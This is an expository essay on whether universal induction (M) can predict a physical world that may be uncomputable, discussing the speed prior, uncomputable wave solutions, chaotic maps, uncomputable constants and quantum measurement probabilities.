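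The remaining argument appeals to indifference. Hutter suggests that if we knew only that the universe was computable, a random program would be a reasonable starting point. But we could just as easily be indifferent among histories, which leads to the fair-coin law, under which the past gives no information about the future. Hutter replies that the world has some effective structure, and that anyone who does science already assumes this. That is a reason to prefer M to the fair-coin law, but it is not evidence that any process selects worlds by selecting programs.

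### Which machine runs the programs?

Schmidhuber considers the choice of universal machine unimportant because any such machine can run another's programs after reading a fixed compiler. If the compiler in each direction is 100 bits long, the probabilities two machines assign to the same string differ by a factor of at most 2^100, or about 10^30, however long the string is.

The answer is less satisfying when M is meant to be the real distribution over worlds. A statistician may choose a machine for convenience, but if programs are literally running, there must be a fact about which machine runs them. A factor of 10^30 can reverse the odds between two worlds that agree on everything seen so far. The machine might also be stronger than a Turing machine, and some of its worlds would then be uncomputable. Observers inside a world have no obvious way to find out which machine runs it.

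### Finding the observer

The program that generates a world can be much shorter than any program that generates an observer's data. Hutter illustrates this with a program that prints the binary numbers in order: 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. Its output contains every finite history, including ours, so it is a perfect and extremely short theory of everything. But to predict anything, observers must specify where in the output they are, which takes about as many bits as writing out the history.

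Hutter therefore adds the length of the program for the world to the length of the program that extracts the observer's data from it. By this measure, using Schmidhuber's program for all worlds gives a slightly longer total than using the program for one world alone, because specifying that world already takes as many bits as its own program.

Specifying an observer's location within an ordinary universe seems to take few bits. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed, so an index for the Sun takes about 75 bits. The Earth takes 3 more bits and one person among seven billion takes 33, for a total of 111. He guesses that a straightforward program for the Standard Model and gravity would fill ten pages, or about 160,000 bits, and that the shortest might be a tenth of that. Specifying the location adds at most 111 bits to M's total loss and about 38 to the bound on its total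 squared error.

An index can identify a person, but the extraction program must also find the right nerve signals or camera memory in the physical state and read them in the right order. Hutter includes this task in his definition but does not estimate how many bits it takes. It could easily take far more than 111, though the number is still fixed. Quantum outcomes add a growing number of bits, one for each fair binary outcome, but a predictor that used the true law would incur these too.

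### A prior that counts running time

M ignores running time, but a machine that actually ran all programs would spend much longer on some worlds than on others. Schmidhuber's speed prior takes this into account. It is based on the postulate that the total prior probability of everything that takes more than t steps to compute is at most a constant divided by t.

The speed prior of x is the probability that the output of a coin-tossing machine begins with x. The machine starts with a budget of one step. When it has used up its budget, it tosses a coin, doubling the budget on heads and stopping on tails. When it needs another bit of program, it tosses a coin for that bit and halves the budget. If two programs have equal length but one takes a thousand times as long, the slower one gets roughly a thousandth of the weight, because the machine needs about ten more heads to run it.

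An algorithm can compute the speed prior's predictions to any desired accuracy, which is not true of M's. But the speed prior can predict much worse than M when the world takes many steps to compute. If a deterministic program needs t(n) steps to produce the first n observations, the speed prior's total loss on them is at most log₂ t(n) plus a constant. When t(n) is n², the logarithm is about 40 bits after a million observations. When t(n) is 2^n, the bound is no better than the loss from guessing every bit. M's loss stays below a constant in both cases.

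Schmidhuber drew four predictions from the speed prior:

- The probability that the universe will last 2^n times longer than it has so far is at most 2^−n. For n = 10, that is less than one in a thousand. He assumes here that early states are not unusually hard to compute.
- Apparent randomness, such as the timing of radioactive decay, comes from a fast pseudo-random generator.
- Large-scale quantum computers will not work well.
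- Algorithms that depend on truly random input will not scale well.

The prediction about quantum computers is the easiest to test. A direct simulation of n qubits must track 2^n amplitudes, which is about 10^90 for 300 qubits. A large, working quantum computer would be strong evidence against the speed prior, unless someone found a much faster classical method of simulating it. The prediction about randomness is harder to refute, as Schmidhuber admitted, because failing to find the generator doesn't show that none exists. He attributed the lack of supporting evidence to how few people had looked.

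### Physical law as a result of induction

If physics supplies computable probabilities, M's predictions agree with those of physics in the long run. In *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental*, the physicist Markus Müller (2017) asks whether the laws of physics might therefore be a consequence of induction rather than, as is usually supposed, the reason it works.

The longer account, *Law without law* (Müller, 2019), postulates that an observer's state is a finite string of bits, and that the chance of the next bit is the one M gives, after rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. The postulates do not refer to an external world. The chances are also distinct from the observer's beliefs. For example, an insect at the edge of a table may have a high chance of experiencing a fall, even if it cannot believe anything.

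Regularities then tend to persist. After n ones in a row, the chance of a zero falls roughly as 1/n. More generally, M is a mixture of laws. Apart from complications due to the rescaling, drawing a stream from M is therefore like picking a law at random, with short laws favoured, and letting it generate the stream. The observer would seem to live in a world with a simple, computable, probabilistic law. Müller claims to prove this and to derive some features of quantum theory, including violations of Bell's inequality without faster-than-light signals.

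Müller disagrees with Schmidhuber about the choice of machine. He argues that no universal machine can be the correct one, and he counts as predictions only what all of them agree on. (His 2017 version restricted the choice to an infinite subset of machines.) This avoids an arbitrary choice, but changing the machine can give a particular next bit almost any probability. The theory therefore makes no numerical prediction for a single event, such as the 50% chance that a photon passes through a half-silvered mirror. Müller also concedes that his postulates describe observers who never forget anything.

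If Müller is right, M cannot fail, because it is the fundamental law. That law would be uncomputable, since M's predictions are only limit-computable, but the laws that observers discover would be computable. The theory assumes M at the outset, and part of Müller's reason for taking it seriously is that known physics appears to be computable, so the theory is not independent evidence that M works in our world.

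### Does Gödel's theorem rule out a computed universe?

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025), Faizal, Krauss and colleagues claim to prove that the universe cannot be a simulation. They represent a future theory of quantum gravity as a formal system with finitely many axioms and mechanical rules of proof. If the system is consistent and can express arithmetic, Gödel's theorem implies that some true statements in its language have no proof within it. Faizal and colleagues identify these statements with physical facts, such as the detailed microscopic states of certain black holes. They then add a non-algorithmic "truth predicate" that certifies these statements as true, and claim that nature contains it. Since every simulation is algorithmic, they conclude that none could reproduce the universe.

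In *Provability vs. Execution*, a short comment he describes as a personal research project, Redden (2025) replies that they confuse what a system can prove with what it can run. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton. Its long-run fate is undecidable in general, but a computer can always calculate its next step. Undecidability would prevent a simulation only if nature had to settle an undecidable question to get from one state to the next.

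Redden's objection is correct, and for the same reason Gödel's theorem does not undermine M's guarantee. *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness* (2026) makes a related distinction. It treats Gödel's theorem as a result about the limits of formal reasoning, and Roger Penrose's theorem on gravitational collapse as a result about the nature of spacetime as physical theory models it.

Another theorem, by Gregory Chaitin, concerns statements that a particular string has a Kolmogorov complexity above some bound. Faizal and colleagues wrongly take it to mean that every sentence above a certain complexity is undecidable. If s is a very long random string, the sentence "s = s" is extremely complex, but its proof takes one line. The theorem also doesn't limit what a program can produce. A program that prints all binary strings in order will print many whose high complexity the formal system can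 never prove.

Faizal and colleagues also suggest that the collapse of quantum states might be non-algorithmic. If so, and if this made the probabilities of observations uncomputable, the convergence guarantee would no longer be justified. But this physical hypothesis does not follow from Gödel's theorem and would need experimental evidence.

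## A wave equation with a computable start and an uncomputable solution

Zuse's and Schmidhuber's worlds are computable by construction, because a program produces each successive state. Physicists instead state most known laws as differential equations for quantities that vary continuously in space and time. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in *The wave equation with computable initial data* (1981) that one such law, the wave equation, which describes sound and light, can lead from a computable starting state to an uncomputable later one. If a detector could display the uncomputable amplitude, M's convergence guarantee might fail in a world with familiar physics.

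### Computable numbers and functions

A real number x is computable if an algorithm can take any whole number n and output a fraction that differs from x by less than 2^−n. For example, π is computable. An example of an uncomputable number is h, the sum of 2^−k over every k for which the kth program in a list of all programs halts. The kth binary digit of h is 1 exactly when the kth program halts. Like Ω, h is still lower-semicomputable.

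The definition uses nearby fractions rather than decimal digits because, as Graça, Zhong and Buescu mention in *An ordinary differential equation defined by a computable function*, even multiplying by three would be uncomputable with digits. If the input begins 0.3333, the product might be slightly below or above 1, and as long as the 3s continue, a program can't decide whether to write 0 or 1 before the decimal point.

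A function F is computable if a program can calculate F(x) to any requested precision from good enough approximations to x. The number x need not be computable, because the approximations could come from a "magic box", as Myrvold explains in *Computability in Quantum Mechanics*. The program has to answer after reading a finite approximation, so its answer must be accurate to the requested precision for every number that fits the approximation. Computable functions are therefore continuous. A step function that is 0 for negative numbers and 1 for all others is not computable, because no finite approximation to zero rules out every negative number.

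### An uncomputable slope

In 1971 the logician John Myhill published a computable function whose derivative is continuous but not computable. One way to build such a function is to start from a flat line and add a wiggle for each halting program. If program k halts after s steps, its wiggle is centred on 2^−k, with a slope of 4^−k at its centre and a width of 2^−(s+k+2). The later the program halts, the narrower and lower its wiggle. Running the first m programs for m steps each is enough to calculate the function's height to within 2^−m, since all other wiggles are lower than that.

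The slope at 2^−k is 4^−k if program k halts, however long it takes to halt, and 0 if it doesn't, so an algorithm for the derivative would solve the halting problem. Each of these slopes is individually a computable number, even though the derivative as a whole is uncomputable.

To make a single slope uncomputable, one can add up the contributions of all the halting programs at the same point. Boche and Pohl (2022), in *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability of solutions*, use the series

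u(t) = Σ 2^−φ(n) · pₙ(t),

where φ(1), φ(2), … are the numbers of the halting programs in the order in which a search finds them. Each pₙ is a sum of sine waves:

pₙ(t) = (1/G(n)) · Σ sin(kt)/(k² log k), with G(n) = Σ 1/(k log k),

and both sums run from k = 2 to n + 1. Differentiating sin(kt) brings out a factor of k, so at t = 0 the sum of the slopes is exactly G(n), and pₙ has slope 1 there for every n. The slope of u at 0 is therefore Σ 2^−φ(n), which is h.

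The height of u is still computable. The sum of 1/(k² log k) stays below a fixed number while G(n) grows without limit, so the heights of the waves pₙ tend to zero. After m terms, the remaining error is at most a constant divided by G(m+1). The calculation is impractically slow, because G grows like the logarithm of a logarithm and is only about 5 after 10^35 terms. But the definitions of computability and M put no limit on computing time.

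### How a wave turns slope into amplitude

Suppose a wave in three dimensions starts at rest with the shape f, and choose units in which its speed is 1. Kirchhoff's formula, a 19th-century solution of the wave equation, gives the amplitude at a place x and a later time t:

u(x, t) = d/dt [ t × (average of f over the sphere of radius t around x) ].

Only the points at distance t matter, because their influence arrives at exactly time t. The derivative in front makes the amplitude depend on the slope of f as well as its height. On a string, by contrast, the initial shape splits into two half-height copies that travel in opposite directions, so the amplitude is (f(x−t) + f(x+t))/2 and a computable shape remains computable.

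The slope has its full effect when the wave comes to a focus. Let the initial shape depend only on the distance r from a centre, so that f = q(r). Its average over a sphere around the centre is simply q(t), and the formula becomes

u(centre, t) = q(t) + t·q′(t).

Boche and Pohl use an initial shape q(r) that is zero except in a shell between r = π and r = 3π. The contributions from the sphere of radius 2π all reach the centre at time 2π, and the amplitude there is then q(2π) + 2π·q′(2π). If q is the series above, moved so that its uncomputable slope lies at 2π and smoothed to zero at the edges of the shell, then q(2π) is 0 and the amplitude is 2πh. So a wave with a computable start has an uncomputable amplitude at a computable place and time.

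This series is a later refinement of the 1981 result, and Boche and Pohl describe it as significantly sharper because its slopes meet stricter smoothness conditions. They say the 1981 work also gave solutions that are uncomputable at particular computable times and positions. A shell with Myhill-style wiggles would give a weaker effect. The amplitude at the centre would be computable at each of a sequence of moments, but no single algorithm could calculate all the amplitudes.

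The uncomputability of 2πh is also extremely local. At any distance r > 0 from the centre, the amplitude at time t = 2π is

[ (t + r)·q(t + r) − (t − r)·q(t − r) ] / 2r,

which contains no derivative and is computable whenever r is. As r shrinks, the division by 2r magnifies any error in q, so the calculation needs more and more precision, and at r = 0 it breaks down. Pour-El and Zhong (1997), in *The Wave Equation with Computable Initial Data*, found a less local failure: a wave with computable initial data can be uncomputable in every neighbourhood of every point of a bounded region of space and time.

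Boche and Pohl also prove that no algorithm can reliably tell troublesome initial shapes from harmless ones. If a troublesome shape is multiplied by a computable number λ from 0 to 1, the amplitude at the focus is computable only when λ is exactly 0. An algorithm that halted on every harmless shape and no others could therefore confirm that λ is exactly 0, which is impossible for the same reason that the step function is uncomputable.

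### When an equation preserves computability

Pour-El and Richards later set out a general criterion in *The First Main Theorem and Its Applications*, a chapter of their 1989 book. It applies to linear operators, which turn one function into another so that the sum of two inputs gives the sum of their outputs. Examples are differentiation and the operation that takes a wave's initial shape to its shape a second later.

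The criterion depends on a norm, a measure of a function's size. The uniform norm is the function's greatest height above or below zero. An operator A is bounded if there is a constant C such that

‖Af‖ ≤ C·‖f‖ for every f.

Differentiation is unbounded in the uniform norm, since sin(nx)/n has size 1/n and its derivative, cos(nx), has size 1.

Myrvold's statement of the theorem requires A to be closed, a technical condition that most operators in physics meet. It also requires that an algorithm can calculate A's effect on a set of basic functions from which all the others can be approximated. If A is bounded, it takes every computable function to a computable one, but if A is unbounded, it takes some computable function to an uncomputable one. The bounded case holds because an error of size ε in the input causes an error of at most Cε in the output. To prove the unbounded case, one picks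 tiny inputs that have large outputs, assigns one to each halting program, and adds them up, as in the series for u.

Whether wave motion is bounded depends on the norm. It is unbounded in the uniform norm, because focusing can turn a low, steep ripple into a high peak. It is bounded in the energy norm, because the wave equation conserves a wave's energy, which is the integral over space of its squared slope plus its squared rate of change. Ketland (2000), summarizing the book, reports that data computable in the energy norm always evolve into data computable in that norm. The peak can still be uncomputable, because a spike of height 1 and width w in three dimensions has an energy roughly proportional to w, so two waves can be very close in the energy norm and still differ by 1 at a point.

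Heat is easier to handle than waves because it spreads out and smooths irregularities. Its evolution is bounded even in the uniform norm, and according to *The Structure of Computability in Analysis and Physical Theory*, heat "will always dissipate computably".

Myrvold argues that the uncomputable cases could never be tested. An experimenter can set up initial conditions only with some error, so a prediction is testable only if small changes in those conditions don't change it much. He calls this requirement the principle of regularity. The wave at the focus violates it. Adding a ripple of height 0.001 with a slope of 1,000 to the shell changes the amplitude at the centre by more than 6,000. Even in a chaotic system, a sufficiently precise measurement of the present determines the near future to any desired accuracy, but here no precision in measuring the shell's height is enough.

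Every case of uncomputability that Myrvold reviewed involved a discontinuity of this kind. He suggests that this may be general, but cautions that nonlinear equations could be exceptions. A linear operator is either continuous in a way an algorithm can use or discontinuous everywhere, but a nonlinear one might depend continuously on its data even though no algorithm can calculate how closely its output tracks that data. Mathematicians had hardly explored such cases when he wrote, and the equations of general relativity and fluid flow are nonlinear.

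### Why there is no wave computer

In *The Wave Propagator Is Turing Computable*, Weihrauch and Zhong (1999) asked whether the theorem casts doubt on Turing's thesis. They proved that wave motion is computable for continuously differentiable starting shapes if the algorithm receives approximations to the slopes as well as the heights. This works because Kirchhoff's formula gives the amplitude at time t as an average of heights plus t times an average of slopes, and a program can calculate both averages from such data. The result does not guarantee anything about the slopes of the new wave, so one order of differentiability is lost. This loss does not occur in Sobolev spaces, whose norms combine the average squares of a function and its derivatives.

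In *non-computable waves*, a post by Weihrauch (2000), Klaus Weihrauch considers three ways to use the 1981 wave to compute something that no Turing machine can:

- Prepare the initial shape exactly. This would require infinitely many conditions to hold, and measurements can guarantee only finitely many.
- Prepare a sequence of shapes whose heights come ever closer to the right ones. The later waves need not converge to anything, because the shapes may still have the wrong slopes.
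- Control the slopes too. The later waves then do converge to the uncomputable one, but no algorithm can list the slopes to aim for. An experimenter would need the uncomputable information before starting.

Weihrauch concludes only that such a machine seems very unlikely, and he admits that it is unclear how much argument is needed to show that an experiment is impossible. His argument also applies only to machines that people build. If a wave with an uncomputable slope occurred naturally, nobody would have to prepare it, but the uncomputability would then already be in the initial state rather than being created by a physical law.

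### Quantum evolution

By contrast, Baez (1983) proved in *Recursivity in Quantum Mechanics* that under the Schrödinger equation, which governs how quantum states change, the evolution of any number of electrically charged particles is computable from their initial state, masses and charges and Planck's constant. The energy operator in the equation is unbounded, but the evolution it generates preserves the norm of the state, so the evolution satisfies the criterion with C = 1. Weihrauch reports that Ning Zhong later proved a similar result for a single particle under an external force.

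The norm here is the square root of the integral of the squared wave function, so values at isolated points don't affect it. Baez concedes that ignoring those values would be artificial for a classical wave. It is natural in quantum mechanics, because two wave functions whose difference has zero norm give the same expected value for every measurable quantity.

Uncomputable probabilities can still arise when a measurement is too sharp. Myrvold gives a case in which the state and the measured quantity are both computable, but the probability of a result strictly between 0 and 1 is uncomputable. The result has a positive probability of being exactly 0, so moving the lower end of the interval even slightly below 0 makes the probability jump. If no value with positive probability lies at or near the ends of the interval, the probability is computable.

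The logician Georg Kreisel wondered whether the ratio of two energy levels of some large molecule might be uncomputable, and Baez left the question open. Pour-El and Richards later proved that each discrete level is a computable number if an algorithm can calculate how the energy operator acts on a set of basic states. The complete sequence of levels may still be uncomputable.

### An equation with no computable solution

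In 1979, two years before the wave theorem, Pour-El and Richards published an ordinary differential equation with a computable right-hand side and no computable solution. Graça and colleagues object that the uncomputability isn't genuine in either case because both problems are ill-posed: the wave is unstable, and the 1979 equation has more than one solution.

The equation dx/dt = 2√x is a simple example of an equation with several solutions. If x starts at 0, it can stay there forever or leave at any moment and grow as the square of the time since it left. But any upward push, however weak, forces x to leave at once, and after one second it is at least 1.

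One can use this sensitivity to build an equation with only uncomputable solutions. The equation assigns each program a period of time. At the start of the period a particle is at 0, and the equation drives it away from 0 in whichever direction it begins to move. If the program halts after s steps and outputs 1, the equation adds an upward push of size 2^−s. If it outputs 0, the push is downward, and in all other cases there is no push. At the end of the period, the equation returns the particle to exactly 0. The right-hand side is computable because programs that halt late add almost nothing. But a computable solution would sort all programs into two groups, one containing every program that outputs 1 and the other every program that outputs 0. No algorithm can do this, because a program could apply the sorting algorithm to itself and then output the opposite of what its group requires.

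When a program never halts, this equation does not determine the particle's direction, so it is not yet a law that M could learn or fail to learn. It needs a rule for choosing among its solutions. Even slight random jostling would provide one, and it would also mask the weakest pushes. If the jostling follows a computable probability law, so does the particle's motion.

Graça and colleagues constructed a well-posed equation to show that some uncomputability remains. Its solution is unique and computable for as long as it exists, but it goes to infinity at time α = Σ 2^−a(i), an uncomputable number of the same type as h. Anyone who recorded the position at successive moments before α would still collect computable data.

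### What a detector would record

Real detectors occupy some volume, so they respond to the average of a wave over a region, and this alone removes the uncomputable amplitude. Any initial shape is a sum of pure waves of different wavelengths, and if the wave starts at rest, each of them oscillates without exceeding its initial strength. The total squared error of an approximation therefore never exceeds its initial value, and the average over any region of positive volume is computable. The argument covers even the waves of Pour-El and Zhong. A shortest possible wavelength would also remove the uncomputable amplitude, because the slope h depends on arbitrarily fine ripples. Sound in air, for example, has no ripples finer than the spacing of the molecules.

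Limited precision can by itself make the detector's readings uncomputable. A display that rounds to the nearest unit is a step function. Suppose it shows 1 when the average is at least zero and 0 otherwise. In the kth of a series of experiments, let the average be −2^−s if program k halts after s steps and zero if it never halts. Every average is computable to any precision, but computing what the display shows would solve the halting problem, because it shows 0 exactly when program k halts.

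Noise prevents this. If the signal includes random noise with a smooth, computable law, a slight change in the average changes the probability of each reading only slightly, and an algorithm can calculate that probability. The law of the readings is then a computable measure, so M's convergence guarantee applies. Errors in preparing the initial shape can also help. If they follow a computable law, the observations follow a mixture of computable laws, which is itself computable.

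With noise, even a detector at a perfect point would add little to M's loss. Suppose the readings follow a bell curve of width σ centered on the true amplitude, and a computable rival law uses a rounded amplitude that is wrong by σ/1,000. The rival's expected excess loss is about 0.0000007 bits per reading, or 0.7 bits after a million readings. M's total loss exceeds the rival's by at most the length of the rival's program.

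Suppose that a noiseless detector could read the digits of h from the focus. M would lose only about log₂ n bits on the first n digits, because a program given the number of the first n programs that halt can run them until that many have stopped. With different weights in the series, the digits would be those of Ω instead of h, and M would lose about n bits on the first n. But if the amplitude is about one metre and the finest possible reading is the Planck length, the detector can show only about 116 binary digits, so M would lose at most about 116 bits plus a constant.

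## Physical states and constants that are uncomputable real numbers

The wave of Pour-El and Richards starts in a computable state, but a classical world would do so only by an extraordinary coincidence. Classical physics describes positions and velocities by real numbers. Almost every real number is uncomputable, as is almost every endless series of fair coin tosses, because there are only countably many programs. Constants of nature could be uncomputable too, since no known principle requires that a program can generate their digits. The consequences for M depend on how many of these digits ever influence an observation.

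### The doubling map

*Indeterminism in Physics, Classical Chaos and Bohmian Mechanics* (Gisin 2018) illustrates chaos with a system whose state is a number x between 0 and 1. Each step doubles x, then subtracts 1 if the result is 1 or more. In binary, this removes the first digit after the point and moves the others one place to the left, so 0.1011… becomes 0.011… and then 0.11…. The observer sees only whether x is in the left or right half of the interval, which Gisin interprets as rain or sunshine. The first digit alone determines the half, so the first n observations give the first n binary digits of the starting point.

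Almost every starting point is uncomputable, and the sequence of observations is then uncomputable too, because a program that produced the sequence would also produce the starting point. But if the starting point is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, the observations "right, left, right" have probability 1/8, because they occur exactly when it lies between 5/8 and 6/8. In general, the starting points that lead to a given record of n observations fill an interval of length 2^−n, so the observations have the same distribution as tosses of a fair coin. This distribution is computable, so M's convergence guarantee holds in full. As with real coin tosses, M's loss of about n bits is within a constant of the best possible.

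The initial state can follow a non-uniform or even uncomputable law, as long as its probability density is bounded. If the density never exceeds 1,000, any record of n observations has probability at most 1,000 × 2^−n, so the true law itself loses at least n − 10 bits. However long the record, M loses at most about 10 bits plus a constant more than the true law.

A predictor that knew every digit of the initial state would have zero loss. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that M's total loss exceeds that of such a predictor, even one with an infinitely long program, by at most the information that the predictor's program contains about the data, plus a constant. They measure this information by how much M's loss would fall if M could consult the program. For example, a physicist who had measured the first 30 binary digits of the initial state could have a total loss about 30 bits lower than M's,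 but M would do as well if it received the same measurement.

### How quickly chaos reveals the digits

Under the doubling map, two starting points a tiny distance δ apart are 2^n·δ apart after n steps, until the gap is comparable to the whole interval. The Lyapunov exponent is the average rate at which the logarithm of such a gap grows. For the doubling map it is ln 2 per step, or one bit per step with base-2 logarithms, which is also the rate at which the observer learns new digits. In several dimensions, errors can grow in some directions and shrink in others. Yakov Pesin proved in 1977 that for smooth systems that preserve volume, the sum of the positive exponents equals the rate at which sufficiently fine observations yield new information. If the starting point is random, even a predictor that knows the true law incurs loss at this rate, so chaos alone causes no excess loss for M.

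In a system without chaos, the digits emerge far more slowly. Suppose a clock hand turns by the same uncomputable fraction of a circle at each step, and an observer sees only which half of the dial it points to. Across all possible starting positions and speeds, there are at most about n³ different records of length n, compared with 2^n for the doubling map. A program can list these records and pick one by its number, which takes about 3·log₂ n bits. M's total loss is therefore at most a small multiple of log₂ n, even though the starting position and speed are both uncomputable.

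### A coin with an uncomputable bias

In the doubling map, the fair-coin law comes from averaging over possible starting states. A constant of nature has only one value, so there may be nothing to average over. If a coin lands heads with probability θ on every toss, and θ is uncomputable, then no computable measure is the true law, so the convergence guarantee doesn't apply.

Yet a short program can learn the bias by counting. The Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator, named after two Soviet information theorists, predicts heads after n tosses with probability

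(a + 1/2) / (n + 1),

where a is the number of heads so far. After seven heads in ten tosses, it gives heads a probability of 7.5/11, or about 0.68. As *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) explains, the estimator is a Bayesian mixture of all possible biases, with density 1/(π√(θ(1−θ))). Almost all of these biases are uncomputable, but the mixture is computable.

After n tosses, every bias within about 1/√n of the observed frequency explains the data almost equally well. Together these biases have roughly 1/√n of the mixture's weight, so the mixture gives the data at least roughly 1/√n of the probability that the best bias gives them. Since −log₂(1/√n) = ½·log₂ n, this is about how much more the mixture loses. The exact bound, which holds for every sequence and every θ, is

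estimator's total loss − total loss with the true bias ≤ ½·log₂ n + 1.

For a million tosses, the right-hand side is about 11 bits, or 0.000011 bits per toss. The estimator belongs to M's mixture, so M's loss exceeds the estimator's by at most a constant, the length of a short program.

Rathmanner and Hutter give the general version: if any computable predictor does well in an uncomputable world, so does M.

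Krichevsky proved that for every predictor, not only M, there is some bias for which the expected excess is at least ½·log₂ n, give or take a constant, according to *Applications of Universal Source Coding to Statistical Analysis of Time Series* (2008). Jorma Rissanen later showed that for any one predictor, almost every bias leads to an excess of nearly this size. Uncomputability still makes a difference. If θ is 1/3, M's expected excess stops growing, because a short program specifies 1/3. For a typical uncomputable θ, both the expected excess and the bound on M's total squared error grow forever, but the average squared error per toss still tends to zero.

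The loss grows in proportion to the number of constants. A die with six uncomputable probabilities has only five free ones, since the six must sum to 1, and a similar estimator loses about (5/2)·log₂ n bits, or 50 bits after a million throws. The Standard Model has about 25 constants that physicists must measure. If the probabilities of observations depend smoothly on these constants, M would lose about 250 bits in learning them all from a million observations.

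### How little the tosses reveal

For a nearly fair coin, the frequency of heads in n tosses typically differs from θ by about 1/(2√n). Finding k binary digits of θ requires reducing this error to about 2^−k, which takes on the order of 4^k tosses. Ten digits take about a million tosses, and twenty take about a trillion. Tossing the coin once every nanosecond since the Big Bang would have given about 44 digits.

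If θ were Ω, those 44 digits would in principle be enough to decide which programs of up to 44 bits halt. An ordinary program could contain that finite list of facts. After n = 4^k tosses, the excess loss of ½·log₂ n is k bits, so M loses about one extra bit for each digit of the bias that the tosses have revealed. A rival whose program contained all of Ω would have infinitely many digits, but almost none of them would help it predict the tosses. M did worse in the earlier example, where each toss depended on a new digit of Ω, because the later digits mattered as much as the first.

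### Do physical quantities have infinitely many digits?

If x is a position on a line one metre long, the doubling map takes only about 116 steps to bring forward digits that represent distances smaller than the Planck length. Gisin denies that such distant digits exist. He assumes that a finite volume can contain only finite information, citing the Bekenstein bound and the fact that every stored bit takes up space. A typical real number contains infinite information, so he concludes that the position of a marble's centre cannot be a real number. He keeps the equations of classical mechanics but assumes that the distant digits of the initial state have no value at first. In the doubling map, each digit acquires a random value as it moves forward. The future is then open, although the equation is deterministic and all testable predictions stay the same.

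Del Santo and Gisin (2019), in *Physics without Determinism*, look for something to replace the real numbers. Cutting every number off after a fixed number of digits would make physics depend on the choice of units. Using only fractions would rule out a perfect square with sides of length 1, because its diagonal is √2. Keeping the computable numbers and replacing the others with random ones would work, but they worry that it is ad hoc. They prefer what they call finite-information quantities. In such a quantity, the jth binary digit has a propensity qⱼ, a fraction that measures its tendency to become 1. The digit's information content is

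1 − H(qⱼ), where H(q) = −q·log₂ q − (1 − q)·log₂(1 − q).

A digit with a definite value contains one bit of information, a digit with propensity 0.3 contains about 0.12 bits, and a digit with propensity 1/2 contains none. The total over all the digits must be finite.

This condition also limits M's excess loss. Suppose the doubling map reads out the digits of such a quantity, and each digit takes its value independently with a fixed propensity. The expected loss on digit j is H(qⱼ) bits under the true law and exactly one bit under the fair-coin law. The fair-coin law's total expected excess is therefore at most the quantity's information content, and M's is at most that content plus a constant. The bound holds even if the propensities are uncomputable, which the definition allows. The thesis *Indeterministic finite-precision physics and intuitionistic mathematics* (2021) points out that they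 can approach 1/2 fast enough to keep the information content finite while following a pattern that no algorithm produces.

Critics have challenged both the argument and the replacement. Kwok (2020), in *Should Classical Physics Be Interpreted Indeterministically?*, calls the argument a straw man because it confuses a physical quantity with the number that represents it. A pencil has a definite length, but the number that represents it depends on the unit. Determinism requires only that the world has a definite state, whether or not any number physically exists. This criticism is fair against talk of digits being "really real", but the doubling map still involves infinite information. If a definite state determines every later observation, it determines an infinite record of lefts and rights, whatever the units. Kwok leaves open whether a definite state itself involves infinite information.

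The 2021 thesis questions the principle of finite information. The Bekenstein bound limits entropy, but physicists count the entropy of a continuous system by first dividing its possible states into small regions, which already discards the digits in dispute. Similarly, limits on how much information people can store need not apply to how much is required to describe a state completely. The thesis concludes that no evidence settles whether real numbers describe physical quantities exactly, which seems right.

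Giving each binary digit a separate propensity also creates a technical problem. A length very close to 1/2, but possibly slightly more or less, begins either 0.0111 or 0.1000 in binary. Each of these four digits could be 0 or 1, but the first determines the other three, and a list of independent propensities can't express this. In *From Quantum Cryptography to Intuitionism and beyond* (2026), Gisin describes finite-information quantities as "not real mathematics" and favours intuitionistic mathematics, in which a number can develop over time. He also accepts a correction from the computer scientist Gilles Brassard and colleagues that new information about a number may change all of its digits instead of adding one at the end. Del Santo and Gisin call the open question of when an indefinite quantity becomes definite the classical measurement problem.

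Most of this dispute makes no difference to M. The observations of the doubling map follow the fair-coin law whether chance picked all the digits of the starting point at once or picks each one when it is needed. Gisin's view would also help with the coin if a computable chance process supplied the missing digits of θ. The law of the tosses would then be a computable average over possible biases, as in the Krichevsky–Trofimov mixture, so the convergence guarantee would apply.

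### A starting point that would cause serious damage

M can handle the doubling map because the starting point is chosen at random, and the coin because knowing a few digits of its bias allows predictions nearly as good as knowing them all. A state would seriously harm M's predictions only if no computable chance process had picked it, M could not approximate its digits, and the system kept revealing new ones.

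Suppose a law of nature set the starting value of the doubling map to exactly Ω. The true law would then predict every observation with certainty, while M would lose about n bits on the first n observations. An uncomputable starting value does not always cause so large a loss. If it were h, the number from the wave example that encodes the halting problem, M would lose only about log₂ n bits.

Nobody could discover by computation that the start was special. The digits of Ω pass every effective test for fair coin tosses, so the record would look just like one from a random start. M's loss is excessive only compared with that of a predictor that has the digits from another source.

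The damage also requires the system to be almost perfectly isolated. Suppose random jolts with a smooth, computable distribution shift x by about 2^−30 at each step. A rival law that uses only the first 35 digits of Ω starts with an error of at most 2^−35. This error has almost the same effect as a slight change in the first jolt, so the rival predicts nearly as well as the true law. Its program needs only about 35 bits to specify the starting state, so M's total excess loss is at most about 35 bits plus a constant.

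## Random outcomes of quantum measurements

The doubling map's observations are random only because its starting point is random. On the usual interpretation of quantum theory, measurements add randomness even when an experimenter knows the state exactly, and an endless record of their results is almost certainly uncomputable. However, M's convergence guarantee depends on the probabilities of the results, which a computer can calculate.

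### The Born rule as a computable law

Max Born proposed in 1926 that quantum theory predicts only how probable each result of a measurement is. If a system is in the state ψ, and φᵢ is the state that corresponds to result i, then

P(i) = |⟨φᵢ|ψ⟩|²,

where the bracket is the overlap of the two states, a sum of products of their components.

When a system has finitely many distinguishable states, these components form a finite list of complex numbers. A program that can calculate each of them to any precision can also calculate P(i). If the system evolves for a time t before the measurement, the program first multiplies ψ by the matrix e^(−iHt/ħ), where the Hamiltonian H represents the system's energy. The program can calculate this matrix with the usual series for the exponential, whose error after any number of terms has a computable bound. For a sequence of measurements, it repeats these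 steps. So if the state, Hamiltonian and choice of measurements are computable, the measure over records is computable too. For systems with infinitely many states, Baez's theorem covers the evolution of charged particles, though Myrvold's sharp-edged measurements are an exception.

### Measurements that would solve the halting problem

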